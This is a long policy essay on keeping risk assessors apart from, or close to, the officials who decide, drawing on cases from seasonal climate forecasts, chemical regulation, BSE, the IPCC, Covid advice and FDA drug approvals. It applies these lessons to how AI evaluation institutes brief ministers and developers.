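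Researchers have written a great deal about how to co-produce climate information with its users, but they have much less good evidence that doing so leads to better decisions. In 2021, Josephine Chambers and colleagues compared 32 co-production projects from six continents. They identified six approaches, some focused on research and others on changing who holds power. They concluded that none was ideal, and that each suited particular results and carried its own risks. All the projects used co-production, so the comparison can't show what would have happened if the projects' researchers had only published their findings.

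In a 2023 study, Kripa Jagannathan and colleagues collected 26 common claims about how science influences decisions and asked 16 experts which needed more research. One of the priorities was how to define success. Without an agreed definition, one project team may count a well-attended meeting as a success, while another counts only a better harvest.

The evidence is stronger that forecasts can change what farmers do, with or without co-production. Fiona Burlig and colleagues reported in 2024 on a randomised trial in 250 Indian villages, in which some farmers received a forecast of when the monsoon would arrive. Farmers who learned that it would come later than they expected planted less land, and those who got good news spent more on their crops. The farmers hadn't helped to produce the forecast, but it was accurate, arrived before they had to decide, and gave them information they could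 act on. A trial of co-production would need to compare a forecast like this with one that farmers had helped to design, and give both groups the same help in understanding their forecast.

More contact also can't make up for an unsuitable forecast. *Climate Services Can Support African Farmers' Context-Specific Adaptation Needs at Scale* found that weaknesses in the supply of climate services and in the demand for them were reinforcing each other across Africa. Its first recommendation was to change how regional and national bodies produce and present seasonal forecasts, and better communication with rural communities came later. AI evaluators who often brief decision makers may likewise discover that they have been running the wrong tests. That would be a benefit of direct contact only if they have the time and money to design new ones.

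### When the outcome is known

A seasonal forecaster learns within months how much rain fell. One season can't show whether a probability was right, as FUNCEME found when people judged it on a few weeks of rain, but evidence builds up over repeated forecasts. Suppose a forecaster repeatedly gives a 60% chance of a dry season in a region where a third of seasons count as dry. If the 60% is right, about a dozen such forecasts would be needed to show, by the usual statistical standard, that they are better than quoting the historical average. Forecasters can also test a model on decades of past weather. So a forecaster who shades the results to please or frighten a minister runs a fair risk of getting caught.

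AI evaluators can't check their most important estimates this way. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to test them on, and when the risk is small, a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence of its size. The decision maker's response makes it even harder to tell whether a warning was right. Farmers' decisions don't affect whether it rains, but a developer convinced by a warning may fix the problem. Nobody can then observe what would have happened otherwise, and the evaluator may look alarmist because the warning worked.

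Some AI findings can be checked within weeks or months. Other testers can repeat an attack on a model's safeguards, and evaluators can predict how long new safeguards will hold once the public can use the model. If they record these predictions before each briefing, executives and ministers can gradually learn how far to trust the evaluators. But a good record on safeguards would be only weak evidence that the same evaluators are right about catastrophic risk, just as FUNCEME's skill at measuring last month's rain didn't show that it could forecast the next season.

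## Should risk assessors be kept apart from the officials who set policy?

FUNCEME took the blame for the state's decisions partly because farmers couldn't tell its forecast apart from those decisions. Regulators of chemicals, food and nuclear power have argued for decades about whether to separate risk assessment, which means estimating how large a risk is, from risk management, which means deciding what to do about it. That decision also involves costs, politics and public values. An AI institute assesses risk when it estimates how much a model would help an attacker, and a minister manages risk by deciding whether to restrict the model. If the two never talk, the minister can't pressure the institute, but the institute may spend months answering a question the minister didn't have.

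### The Red Book

In the 1970s American agencies began regulating many chemicals that might cause cancer, often on limited evidence. After bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, critics suspected that the agencies adjusted their risk estimates to fit rules they already wanted. Some proposed moving all the assessments to a separate scientific body. Congress asked for a study, and the National Research Council published it in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, which regulators call the Red Book.

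The 1983 report *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* divided risk assessment into four steps: finding out whether a chemical causes harm, how the harm varies with the dose, how much of the chemical people are exposed to, and what these findings imply about the risk, including how uncertain it is. At each step, scientists may have to fill a gap in the evidence with an assumption.

Suppose a high dose gives tumours to a tenth of the rats in a study, and people get a thousandth of that dose. If the risk falls in proportion to the dose, about one person in 10,000 will get a tumour. If it falls with the square of the dose, about one in 10 million will. If small doses are harmless, no one will. A study at one high dose can't show which assumption is right, so the choice depends partly on how cautious the assessors want to be. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy", to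 distinguish them from the wider social and economic choices that belong to risk management.

The committee wanted agencies to keep a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessing a risk and choosing a response, but it advised against putting assessors and regulators in separate institutions. It thought the basic problem was a lack of data, which moving the assessors to another organisation wouldn't fix. It also expected assessors in a separate body to be slower to produce what regulators needed, and feared that a split would disrupt two-way communication between them. The committee compared agencies with different degrees of separation and found that no arrangement had a clear advantage. This is only weak evidence against separation, because the agencies differed in so many other ways that a modest advantage would have been hard to detect.

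The committee preferred changes in procedure. Agencies would write down each assessment and explain why they chose one assumption over another. Independent scientists would review the major assessments, and every agency would follow the same guidelines for filling gaps in the evidence. An official who has to follow a guideline written years earlier can't easily pick the assumption that gives a convenient answer.

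AI institutes could adopt guidelines of this kind now. Before testing a model, an institute could decide whether to count successes from reward hacking and how many tokens to allow. Neither the minister nor the evaluators could then choose these rules after seeing how they affect the result. The evaluators could still brief the minister in person.

### Agreeing on the question

D. Warner North, who had served on the Red Book committee, wrote in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that the Red Book's description of risk assessment and risk management was perhaps its most widely reproduced part. The Red Book also advised assessors and regulators to keep talking to each other.

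Two later committees of the Council called for more such discussion. The first warned in *Understanding Risk* (1996) that a technically sound assessment could still be useless if it addressed the wrong problem. For example, assessors might estimate only cancer risk when people living near a planned incinerator are worried about asthma. The committee recommended that officials, scientists and the people affected discuss the problem before the analysis starts and again as results come in.

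Another committee published *Science and Decisions* in 2009, when some of the Environmental Protection Agency's major assessments had been under way for more than a decade. The committee proposed that regulators and assessors first agree on the problem and the options for dealing with it. The assessors would then compare the risks under each option, and the regulators would decide. Regulators would have a large part in planning the assessment but would not be allowed to influence its results.

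Starting with the decision maker's options can change which tests are worth running. If a minister can either require stronger safeguards or delay a model's release by three months, evaluators should find out how much the safeguards would help and whether anyone could fix the problem in three months. A more precise score for the model's general ability might not affect the choice.

A minister who helps frame the questions for a risk assessment can leave out an awkward one. For example, a minister might ask only whether a model helps beginners make a weapon, and so never hear how much it helps a trained chemist. An institute can guard against this by publishing the questions it was given and keeping the right to add its own.

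### A "remote" risk from beef

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. The Ministry of Agriculture was responsible for both food safety and the prosperity of farmers. In 1988 the government asked a small working party under Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to advise on the disease. The group reported in February 1989 that the risk to people appeared remote, but that the implications would be "extremely serious" if this was wrong.

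A public inquiry into what followed, led by the senior judge Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000 that the government had cited the Southwood report as if it had scientifically established that the risk was remote, when it was a provisional opinion based on little evidence. The government had also stopped mentioning the report's warning about being wrong. In March 1996 ministers announced that BSE had probably caused a new form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in humans. The new form has killed 178 people in Britain.

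Officials believed the risk was remote and wanted to prevent a panic, and the inquiry didn't find that the government had lied. But both advisers and ministers had mixed scientific advice with policy. Southwood's group had gone beyond estimating the risk and judged which precautions were worth taking, without fully explaining its reasons. For example, it advised against putting cattle brains in baby food but proposed no such restriction on food for everyone else. Ministers later relied on another scientific committee for what were really policy decisions. When scientists choose the policy, they have to guess what ministers will accept, and ministers can say they are only following advice.

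Southwood's group already reported to ministers, so better access wouldn't have solved this problem. The inquiry wanted advisers to set out the options and explain their reasoning and uncertainty in public. It also wanted departments to check that the advice made sense before acting on it. This matters for AISI, whose parent department also tries to attract AI companies to Britain. If AISI ever calls a risk "remote", it should itself publish what would change that assessment, so that people are likely to notice if a minister repeats the reassurance without the warning.

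After BSE and other food scares, the European Union created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in 2002. EFSA's scientific panels assess risks, while the European Commission, the member states and the European Parliament make the rules. The Commission had argued that a body outside democratic control shouldn't have the power to legislate. EFSA publishes its opinions and can start an assessment without waiting for a request. If the Commission's draft decision on a genetically modified food differs from EFSA's opinion, the Commission has to explain why. An AI institute with the same rights could brief ministers as often as they liked, because outsiders could compare its published opinion with what the government did.

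An assessor kept apart from politicians may still depend on industry for evidence. Companies seeking approval for a product supply many of the studies that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses. In 2015 EFSA concluded that the weedkiller glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people, a few months after the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed it as probably carcinogenic. The dispute was partly over unpublished industry studies, which EFSA had used and the cancer agency had not. Since 2021 EU law has required EFSA to publish most of the studies that applicants submit. AI institutes depend even more on the companies they assess, which can refuse them access.

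### Who draws the line?

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, questioned the idea of separation in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a book about scientific advisers to American regulators. She argued that there is no natural line between science and policy, and that people negotiate where it falls. They have something to gain from the result, because experts settle the questions that count as science and officials settle those that count as policy. In the rat example, an agency that wants strict limits has a reason to present the proportional assumption as science, and a manufacturer has a reason to call it a policy choice.

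Jasanoff also found that advisory committees tended to succeed politically when scientists and officials had some room to negotiate the line between science and policy. Strict separation would prevent them from negotiating it.

AI evaluation has many choices of this kind. METR bases its time horizon on a 50% success rate. An attacker who can try repeatedly may need a much lower rate, while a hospital would want a much higher one, so no single rate is right for every decision. Reporting that a trial found "no significant effect" also treats a model as safe until somebody shows that it is dangerous. A more cautious evaluator would ask whether the trial had ruled out a large effect. Statisticians can do either calculation, but they have no special authority to decide who should bear the burden of proof.

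This is a good argument against expecting a separate institute to deliver pure facts that need no discussion, but a weaker one against separating the two roles at all. If evaluators record which assumptions they chose and how the result would change under others, a minister can reject an assumption openly instead of pressing for a different number. The Red Book, which also recognised that assessments contain policy choices, recommended much the same.

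### France merges its experts with its regulator

Until the end of 2024, France divided nuclear safety between two public bodies. IRSN did research and gave expert opinions on matters such as whether an ageing reactor could keep running, and the regulator, ASN, made the decisions. The government announced in February 2023 that it wanted to merge them. The National Assembly rejected the first attempt, but parliament passed a new bill in 2024. On 1 January 2025 the merged authority, ASNR, took over the work of ASN and nearly all of IRSN's. According to ASNR (2026), the law's title links the change to the revival of the nuclear industry.

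The government wanted the merger to speed up procedures. According to HCTISN (2023), the official committee on nuclear transparency, the government also promised more transparency, because ASN's duty of openness would extend to the merged body's research and expert work. Before the merger, members of the Assemblée nationale heard that it was also meant to make better use of the link between research and expertise.

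Opponents of the merger thought it threatened independent advice. The trade union federation CGT argued in *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN* that whoever makes a decision must not control the assessment of the risk. IRSN had published its opinions, so outsiders could see when ASN departed from them. Some of IRSN's critics objected to this visibility and said that publishing opinions ASN had requested interfered with ASN's decisions. In a merged body, managers can settle disagreements between assessors and decision makers before the public learns of them. ANCCLI (2024), which represents local committees that monitor nuclear sites, asked for an outside commission to check that the new authority's internal rules were transparent enough.

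Parliament compromised by merging the bodies but keeping expert work and decision-making distinct inside the new one. The law required ASNR to set out in its internal rules how expert work relates to decisions, and to present a draft to OPECST, parliament's office for assessing science and technology. OPECST's members considered it crucial to separate expertise from decisions and to publish expert results. According to ASNR, its governing board adopted the rules in January 2025.

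It is too early to know whether the merger works. ASNR's account of its first year lists a single emergency centre, a clearer budget, a new scientific director and arrangements for publishing expert opinions. These suggest an orderly merger but don't show whether the experts have become more useful or more timid. In October 2026 ASNR was looking for an independent firm to examine the environmental study for two new reactors, according to La Lettre's *L'ASNR cherche un appui technique sur le dossier des EPR2 de Gravelines* (2026). ASNR therefore still wants some outside expertise, though one contract doesn't show that its own has weakened.

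A better test will be how often ASNR's published expert opinions differ from its decisions. If they almost never differ, outsiders won't know whether the experts persuaded the board or learned what it wanted to hear. A government that merges its AI institute into a new AI regulator will have the same problem. It could reduce the problem by requiring the evaluators to record their opinion before the regulator decides, and to publish it no later than the decision.

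### Governments edit the climate summaries

Scientists write the long reports on climate research for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They then meet with government delegates, who go through the summary for policymakers sentence by sentence until all the delegates agree. IPCC (2024) describes this as a dialogue between the people who write the reports and those who will use them. The delegates can block a sentence, but the final text has to be consistent with the scientists' full report.

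*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the drafts that governments received with the final versions of eight summaries. All eight got longer, by 17% to 53%. The paper also classified every change to the 2014 summary on the impacts of climate change. Scientists made 598 of the 886 changes before the approval meeting, after reading governments' written comments, mostly to make the text clearer, more rigorous or better explained. The other 288 were made during the meeting and had more to do with policy relevance, examples and emphasis.

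The evidence is less reassuring for the most sensitive material. The 2014 summary on cutting emissions lost three figures that grouped countries by region or income, and its section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. Countries were then negotiating the Paris Agreement, and such groupings could affect what each country had to do. According to *Politics of approval*, the struggle over country categories peaked at the meeting to approve the summary.

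But government objections didn't always succeed. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative emissions, which are the basis for estimating how much carbon dioxide the world can still emit within a given temperature limit. According to *Changing climate change*, the scientists had expected this and prepared their evidence sentence by sentence. Governments reportedly approved this part of the summary last, and Mach and colleagues found that it had grown from 145 words to 275.

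Mach and colleagues judged the purpose of each change themselves, and one of them, Christopher Field, had co-chaired the group that produced the 2014 impacts summary. Other accounts are more critical. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* repeats a journalist's report that a line from Finland naming fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change was dropped after Saudi objections. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which draws on one author's experience of writing an IPCC chapter, suggests that repeated rounds of comments may lead scientists to avoid clear statements. However, Mach and colleagues found that half the summaries became easier to read by a standard measure of word and sentence length.

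In return for this editing, governments publicly accept the science. De Pryck writes in *Governmental Approval* that approving the summaries gives governments a sense of ownership of them. But a delegate's agreement doesn't inform everyone in the delegate's government. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* found that British legislators misjudged one of the IPCC's central messages, even though Britain had approved it.

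The International AI Safety Report avoids this trade because its writers have the final say. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) calls the report the best available synthesis of the evidence, but argues that no institution yet builds scientific consensus for AI policy. He proposes that NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, try to do this by borrowing from the IPCC.

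Line-by-line approval might help if governments wanted a shared statement of what AI can do, but it would be a poor way to handle findings about particular companies or countries. The IPCC's experience suggests that if AI institutes gave developers or their home governments a veto over the wording, most sentences would stay in, but a table ranking developers' safeguards might be cut. Readers can look up what is missing from an IPCC summary in the full report, but they often can't do this for an AI evaluation because the details are confidential.

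### Two advisers between the scientists and the ministers

More than 350 scientists contributed to SAGE, the group that advised the British government during the Covid-19 pandemic. Their advice reached ministers mainly through Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, Hallett (2025), the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that SAGE had worked well under great pressure and that this arrangement had helped to protect its scientists from political influence. But she found that information flowed only one way. A co-chair of one SAGE subgroup said its advice often seemed to vanish into a black hole, and his fellow co-chair said they had to guess which decisions it had affected.

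The isolation also affected which questions the scientists studied. John Edmunds, who modelled epidemics for the government, told the Inquiry that his group was slow to model lockdowns in detail because he didn't know whether they were politically acceptable. This left a serious gap in early March 2020. *Covid Inquiry* (Dunton, 2025) reports that the Inquiry found the response in early 2020 was "too little, too late", and that acting sooner might have saved more than 20,000 lives. The delay had many causes, but ministers could have told the modellers in one meeting to include lockdowns.

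SAGE's official product was its minutes, which gave a consensus view, left out minority opinions and only occasionally recorded how confident the scientists were. Whitty said he and Vallance described the range of opinion when they briefed the prime minister, but officials who weren't there had only the minutes. Jonathan Van-Tam, Whitty's deputy, defended the consensus. He thought a prime minister given several opinions would just ask the two advisers which to believe, and so end up relying on one person's view. Hallett agreed that the consensus had been useful on balance, but wanted future minutes to include the level of confidence and the reasons for any uncertainty.

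Leaders elsewhere in Britain wanted more direct contact. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, set up her own advisory group partly because she couldn't question SAGE's scientists. In Wales, the public health agency normally reached ministers through the chief medical officer. Mark Drakeford, the first minister, couldn't rule out that he would have acted differently early in 2020 if he had heard the agency's view more directly. Both were speaking with hindsight, which makes it easy to wish they had heard more.

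Direct contact would have had limits. Vallance wrote in his private notes that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, found the difference between relative and absolute risk almost impossible to understand, even after repeated explanations. Ministers also confused scenarios, which show what could happen under certain assumptions, with forecasts. The government used worst-case scenarios to help justify a second lockdown in autumn 2020, and when events turned out differently, people criticised the modellers.

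Some mistakes began with the advisers. The BBC reported that Vallance said scientists had been wrong to think they could fine-tune restrictions to produce a manageable wave of infections. The Inquiry also found that Whitty hadn't wanted Britain to be the first country to give up trying to contain the virus, according to the BBC's Hugh Pym. His reluctance was partly a policy judgement, but ministers could easily have mistaken it for science.

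In public, ministers made the line between advice and policy even harder to see. They used a version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of 30 press conferences in March and April 2020, often with scientific advisers beside them and nobody to explain the economic advice. Hallett concluded that the phrase obscured ministers' responsibility for their own decisions and may have contributed to the abuse that scientists received. SAGE had kept its scientists away from ministers, but this did not protect them from blame.

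The most useful changes brought scientists closer to officials while leaving the two advisers in place. From December 2020 the head of the government's Covid-19 Taskforce attended SAGE meetings, which helped the scientists understand the policies under consideration. From January 2021 Angela McLean, who co-chaired the modelling group, often went to the taskforce's meetings to answer questions, and two of the modellers joined it part-time. Hallett also recommended that governments publish technical advice as early as possible, with exceptions for matters such as national security. The government replied that it would publish SAGE's papers "as and when appropriate" (UK Government, 2026), which leaves ministers considerable discretion.

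AISI could adopt those later arrangements before an emergency shows they are needed. A chief adviser would combine the evidence for ministers, and the people who ran a disputed test would answer questions about it in person. The written advice would record any serious disagreement, and officials would later tell the evaluators how they had used the advice. Ministers would also have to take an interest. In Northern Ireland, ministers complained to the Inquiry that they had seen little of their scientists' work, but Hallett found no evidence that they had ever asked for the papers.

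## What happens when drug reviewers and their superiors disagree?

SAGE's minutes left out minority opinions, so officials who read them couldn't tell where the scientists disagreed. By contrast, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a new drug, it publishes its scientists' reviews, including those by scientists who opposed approval. Senior officials can overrule the reviewers, but they can't remove the objections from the record.

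### From reviewer to signature

A company that wants to sell a new drug sends the FDA its trial results. Specialists in medicine, statistics, pharmacology and other fields each examine their part of the evidence and write a review with a recommendation. Team leaders and the division director add their assessments. For a new type of drug, the head of the office above the division normally signs the decision. That office answers to the Office of New Drugs, then to the director of the FDA's drug centre, and finally to the commissioner, a political appointee.

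A 2007 law requires the FDA to publish the main documents behind each approval, with trade secrets removed. These documents include a summary of any disagreements among the reviewers and how the agency resolved them. An official who disagrees with the summary has to write a separate explanation. Under the law, neither managers nor the reviewer may change a scientific review once it is final. When the FDA turns a drug down, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the problems. For decades, the agency kept these letters confidential.

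Reviewers can also appeal. FDA's *Summary Review* (2016) of the muscular dystrophy drug eteplirsen describes the procedure. A reviewer who can't settle a dispute informally writes to the official one level above whoever made the decision. That official must reply in writing, and the reviewer can continue up to the centre director. In serious cases the director can appoint a special panel, if possible with a member from outside the agency. The last stage is a board chaired by the chief scientist, which doesn't decide who is right about the science. It examines whether the centre considered all the evidence and gave the reviewer a proper hearing, then advises the commissioner whether to send the dispute back.

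The European Medicines Agency's committee on human medicines has a member from each EU state. For each new drug, it appoints two members to lead the assessment with teams from their national agencies. The two have no common boss who can overrule them. The whole committee then adopts an opinion, by vote if necessary, and publishes the names and reasons of members who disagree. The European Commission makes the legal decision and nearly always follows the opinion. A company that gets a negative opinion can ask for a re-examination, for which the committee appoints two new lead assessors.

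### How often the FDA follows its outside advisers

For difficult decisions, the FDA can also convene an advisory committee of outside experts, often with a patient or consumer representative. The committee meets in public, hears from the company and the FDA's reviewers, and takes a non-binding vote. The meeting papers carry the FDA's standard notice that they may contain individual reviewers' conclusions, which are not necessarily the final position of the reviewers or their office. Outsiders can therefore learn of a dispute before it is settled.

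Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 meetings about drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions matched 88% of the advisers' votes. The agency approved about 97% of new drugs after a favourable vote, but it refused only about two-thirds after an unfavourable one. When it approved a drug the advisers had voted against, it usually did so without asking them again, according to the review *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*. Companies may have resubmitted some of these drugs with better evidence.

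In an earlier study, published in 2019, Audrey Zhang and colleagues found that disagreements mostly went in the opposite direction. The FDA departed from 22% of its committees' recommendations between 2008 and 2015, and in about three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than its advisers. The study included medical devices as well as drugs and covered an earlier period, so both results can be right.

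Frequent agreement between the FDA and its committees doesn't show that the committees have much influence. The FDA chooses when to convene one, writes the questions and briefs the members, who look at the same trials as its own staff. The committee and the agency would often agree even if the agency ignored the vote.

### Eteplirsen, 2016

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy lack dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells. They gradually lose the ability to walk, and most die young. Sarepta Therapeutics designed eteplirsen to help about 13% of patients make a shortened form of the protein. The dispute was over accelerated approval. The FDA can grant this for a serious disease if a drug changes a "surrogate endpoint", a laboratory measurement that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. Surrogates have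 the same weakness as the proxies in AI evaluation, because a drug can improve the measurement without helping the patient.

Sarepta's first trial had only 12 boys. After 180 weeks of treatment, the company reported that 17% of their muscle fibres contained dystrophin, up from 1% at the start. Yet the total amount of dystrophin averaged less than 1% of normal. Both figures can be true because the first includes any fibre with a trace of the protein. The FDA then asked for samples from a newer trial, in which dystrophin had risen by an average of 0.2% to 0.3% of the normal level.

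The reviewers unanimously recommended refusal. Ellis Unger, who ran the office that would normally sign the decision, agreed with them, as did the head of the Office of New Drugs. Unger thought patients would need at least 10% of the normal amount of dystrophin, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*. The advisory committee voted 7–6 against accelerated approval. Three of the six votes in favour came from the consumer and patient representatives, and the other members voted 7–3 against.

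Janet Woodcock, the director of the drug centre, overruled the reviewers. She rejected the 10% minimum and argued that smaller increases were reasonably likely to help. She also thought the FDA worried too much about approving useless drugs and too little about "failing to approve a drug that actually works", a mistake that harms patients. More unusually, she told the appeal board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", because without an approval it couldn't afford to keep studying eteplirsen and similar drugs.

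Woodcock had plenty of direct contact with the reviewers, who had briefed her regularly since before Sarepta applied. Unger said these briefings were far more frequent and detailed than usual. She had also taken the reviewers to between six and twelve meetings with patient groups. Woodcock acknowledged that she had been leaning towards approval since 2014 and had wanted to persuade the reviewers. One of them told the board that the team was never sure whether a discussion was about science, policy or politics. On 4 May 2016, before she had seen even their draft reviews, Woodcock told them she intended to approve the drug.

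Woodcock came to understand the reviewers' case well through the briefings, and the board found that Unger had adequate opportunity to make it. But the reviewers also got a good idea of what she wanted. When she circulated a draft of her reasons in July, it included arguments that some reviewers had never seen, and almost nobody offered substantive criticism. One reviewer who knew the relevant research well kept quiet because the decision seemed to have been made. The board feared that Woodcock's early involvement had "chilled scientific debate". An AI evaluator who briefs a chief executive every week before finishing the tests could easily come under the same pressure.

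Sarepta also had direct access to Woodcock. Company officials emailed her to complain about the reviewers' requests and beg for approval, according to Citeline's *Sarepta Complained To Woodcock About Exondys 51 Review Early And Often*.

The appeal rules were written for disputes in which the centre director would settle a disagreement between other people, but in Unger's case the director was one of the parties. The board pointed out that the process would end without anyone else formally reviewing Unger's scientific argument. It urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to review the science himself or appoint experts to do it. Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist and chair of the board, added her own view that the evidence was inadequate and that approving too low a dose could harm patients.

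Califf deferred to Woodcock, the centre director. He said he lacked the technical expertise to decide, and Pink Sheet's *Sarepta's Aftermath* reports that he also didn't want a political appointee interfering in drug approvals. According to the trade publication BioPharma Dive, he concluded that she hadn't given in to pressure and that her involvement was normal for a hands-on manager. His restraint protects reviewers from politicians, but it left them exposed to pressure from Woodcock.

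The FDA required Sarepta to run another trial, and the company was slow to do it. When Sarepta later sought approval for a sister drug, golodirsen, based on the same surrogate, Unger, still in his post, opposed it. Peter Stein, who by then ran the Office of New Drugs, approved it on appeal but criticised the delay to the eteplirsen trial, according to Citeline's *With Sarepta's Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs*. In November 2025 Sarepta announced that a confirmatory trial of golodirsen and another sister drug had missed its main goal. The result supports the reviewers' doubts about tiny increases in dystrophin, though the trial didn't test eteplirsen directly. Europe's committee had recommended refusing eteplirsen in 2018.

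### Aducanumab, 2021

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its developer, Biogen, stopped two large and nearly identical trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. After more data came in, one trial seemed to show that a high dose slowed patients' decline slightly, while the other still showed no benefit.

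FDA staff and Biogen tried to work out together why the results differed. Papers released by the House Oversight Committee record the first meeting of an "FDA & Biogen Collaborative Workstream" on 2 July 2019. Staff of the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees (2022) reported at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges over the following year. The FDA and Biogen also wrote a combined briefing document for the advisory committee, although each would normally write its own.

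Contact between reviewers and companies is common and often useful. FDA staff had helped Sarepta fix an unreliable dystrophin test, for example, and some had watched the laboratory run it. That work improved a measurement before anyone knew the result. With aducanumab, however, FDA staff helped the company explain results that were already in, and then had to judge the explanation.

The contact didn't win over everyone at the FDA. Tristan Massie, an FDA statistician, was listed as attending the first meeting and later wrote the review most damaging to Biogen's case. According to Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*, Massie thought the apparent benefit might have arisen partly because patients on the placebo had declined unusually fast, and that side effects might have revealed to some patients that they were getting the real drug. The neurology officials who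 had worked with Biogen favoured approval, but the documents can't show whether the collaboration persuaded them or they would have read the data that way anyway.

In November 2020 the advisory committee voted on the evidence, with none in favour, ten against and one abstention (Emerson, 2022, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab in Alzheimer's Disease*). Some members also criticised the relationship between the FDA and the company as too collegial, according to Citeline's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong*. The following month the consumer group Public Citizen (2020) complained to the health department's inspector general.

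The FDA then approved the drug on different grounds. At the November meeting, Billy Dunn, the head of its neuroscience office, had said the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate for effectiveness. But in June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval because aducanumab reduced amyloid. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, pointed out that the committee had never discussed that possibility.

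Senior officials had agreed on this approach at a meeting on 26 April. BioPharma Dive reports that only Sylva Collins, the head of biostatistics, did not agree. Patrizia Cavazzoni, who had succeeded Woodcock at the drug centre, wrote that she disagreed with the statisticians' recommendation. According to MM+M's *Memos reveal extent of FDA's internal discord over Aduhelm*, Stein argued that patients could suffer irreversible damage during the years a new trial would take.

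Woodcock, by then acting commissioner, called the evidence very solid and blamed the controversy on "process problems". In Citeline's *Woodcock Attributes Aduhelm Approval Controversy To 'Process Problems'*, she noted that the committee hadn't voted on accelerated approval and suggested that hearing about the agency's internal disagreements could have influenced its members. But the FDA hadn't asked for a vote on accelerated approval, and without Massie's review the committee would have had to rely on an account that the drug's supporters had prepared with its manufacturer.

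After the committee's vote, FDA staff had cited early data on lecanemab and donanemab, two other antibodies that clear amyloid. Large trials later found that both slowed decline modestly, so the argument for the surrogate has held up better than the vote suggested it would. But nobody has established whether aducanumab itself works, because Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 and ended the required trial early.

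### Elevidys, 2023 and 2024

Elevidys, also from Sarepta, is a gene therapy that gives muscle cells instructions for making a small version of dystrophin. Gene therapies are regulated by a different FDA centre, which Peter Marks directed at the time. In 2023 the clinical, statistical and pharmacology reviewers all recommended refusal, according to Citeline's *Sarepta's Elevidys*. The main evidence of benefit was an exploratory analysis of four- and five-year-olds, which the reviewers considered insufficient. The advisory committee voted 8–6 for accelerated approval, as FDAnews' *CBER Director Says Muscular Dystrophy Gene Therapy Deserved Accelerated Approval* reports. Marks overruled the reviewers and approved the therapy for four- and five-year-olds.

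A larger trial, meant to confirm the benefit, enrolled 125 boys aged four to seven. Its main outcome, chosen in advance, was a score for movement skills. Marks reported in *Center Director Decisional Memo* that after a year the treated boys had gained 0.65 points more than those on a placebo (p = 0.24). If the therapy did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. The difference among four- and five-year-olds was larger, at 1.32 points, but it wasn't statistically significant either.

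In June 2024 Marks overruled the reviewers again. He gave Elevidys full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who couldn't. He acknowledged that the trial had missed its main goal but relied on other measures. Treated boys got up from the floor 0.64 seconds faster than the placebo group (p = 0.0025) and covered ten metres 0.42 seconds faster (p = 0.0048). Marks pointed out that the FDA had approved other Duchenne drugs on the basis of timed tests like these.

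The more outcomes a trial measures, the more likely one will look good by chance. The memo reports six movement outcomes for this trial, including the main one. A simple correction divides the usual 0.05 threshold by six, to about 0.008, and both of those results still pass. So Marks had a reasonable argument that the therapy had some effect. But trials name a main outcome in advance to stop people from choosing a favourable one afterwards, and a real improvement of half a second may not matter much to a child. The case was weakest for patients who couldn't walk. It relied partly on comparing changes in arm function in six patients with records of 54 untreated ones.

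Two boys who couldn't walk died of liver failure in 2025 after receiving Elevidys. In November the FDA withdrew its approval for such patients and added its most serious type of warning to the label. Marks and the reviewers had agreed about safety and disagreed about effectiveness, so the deaths don't prove that the reviewers were right. But the evidence of benefit was so thin that it wouldn't take much unexpected harm to outweigh it.

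### What the public record leaves out

In all three disputes, a senior official approved a drug that reviewers wanted to refuse. If a director refuses a drug that the reviewers wanted to approve, the public may never learn of the disagreement, because the law requires publication only after an approval. These three cases therefore don't show that FDA leaders are always more lenient than their staff.

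The FDA narrowed this gap in 2025, when it began publishing its refusal letters. It then came under pressure to pause publication, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, and appeared to have done so by November 2026 (Liu 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). Even when published, the letters explain the agency's decision to the company and needn't mention reviewers who disagreed.

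Senior officials have also played a larger role in some reviews. Under Marty Makary, who was commissioner until May 2026, the FDA created a voucher for products that served national priorities. The agency aimed to review these products in one or two months instead of most of a year, and a council of officials from several disciplines took part. Stein, who had left the agency, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", RAPS reports. Woodcock's reviewers had already found it hard to respond to new arguments within days at the end of a long review. When a council meets a few weeks after the data arrive, reviewers have less time to write a considered objection, although the meeting may also reveal disagreements sooner.

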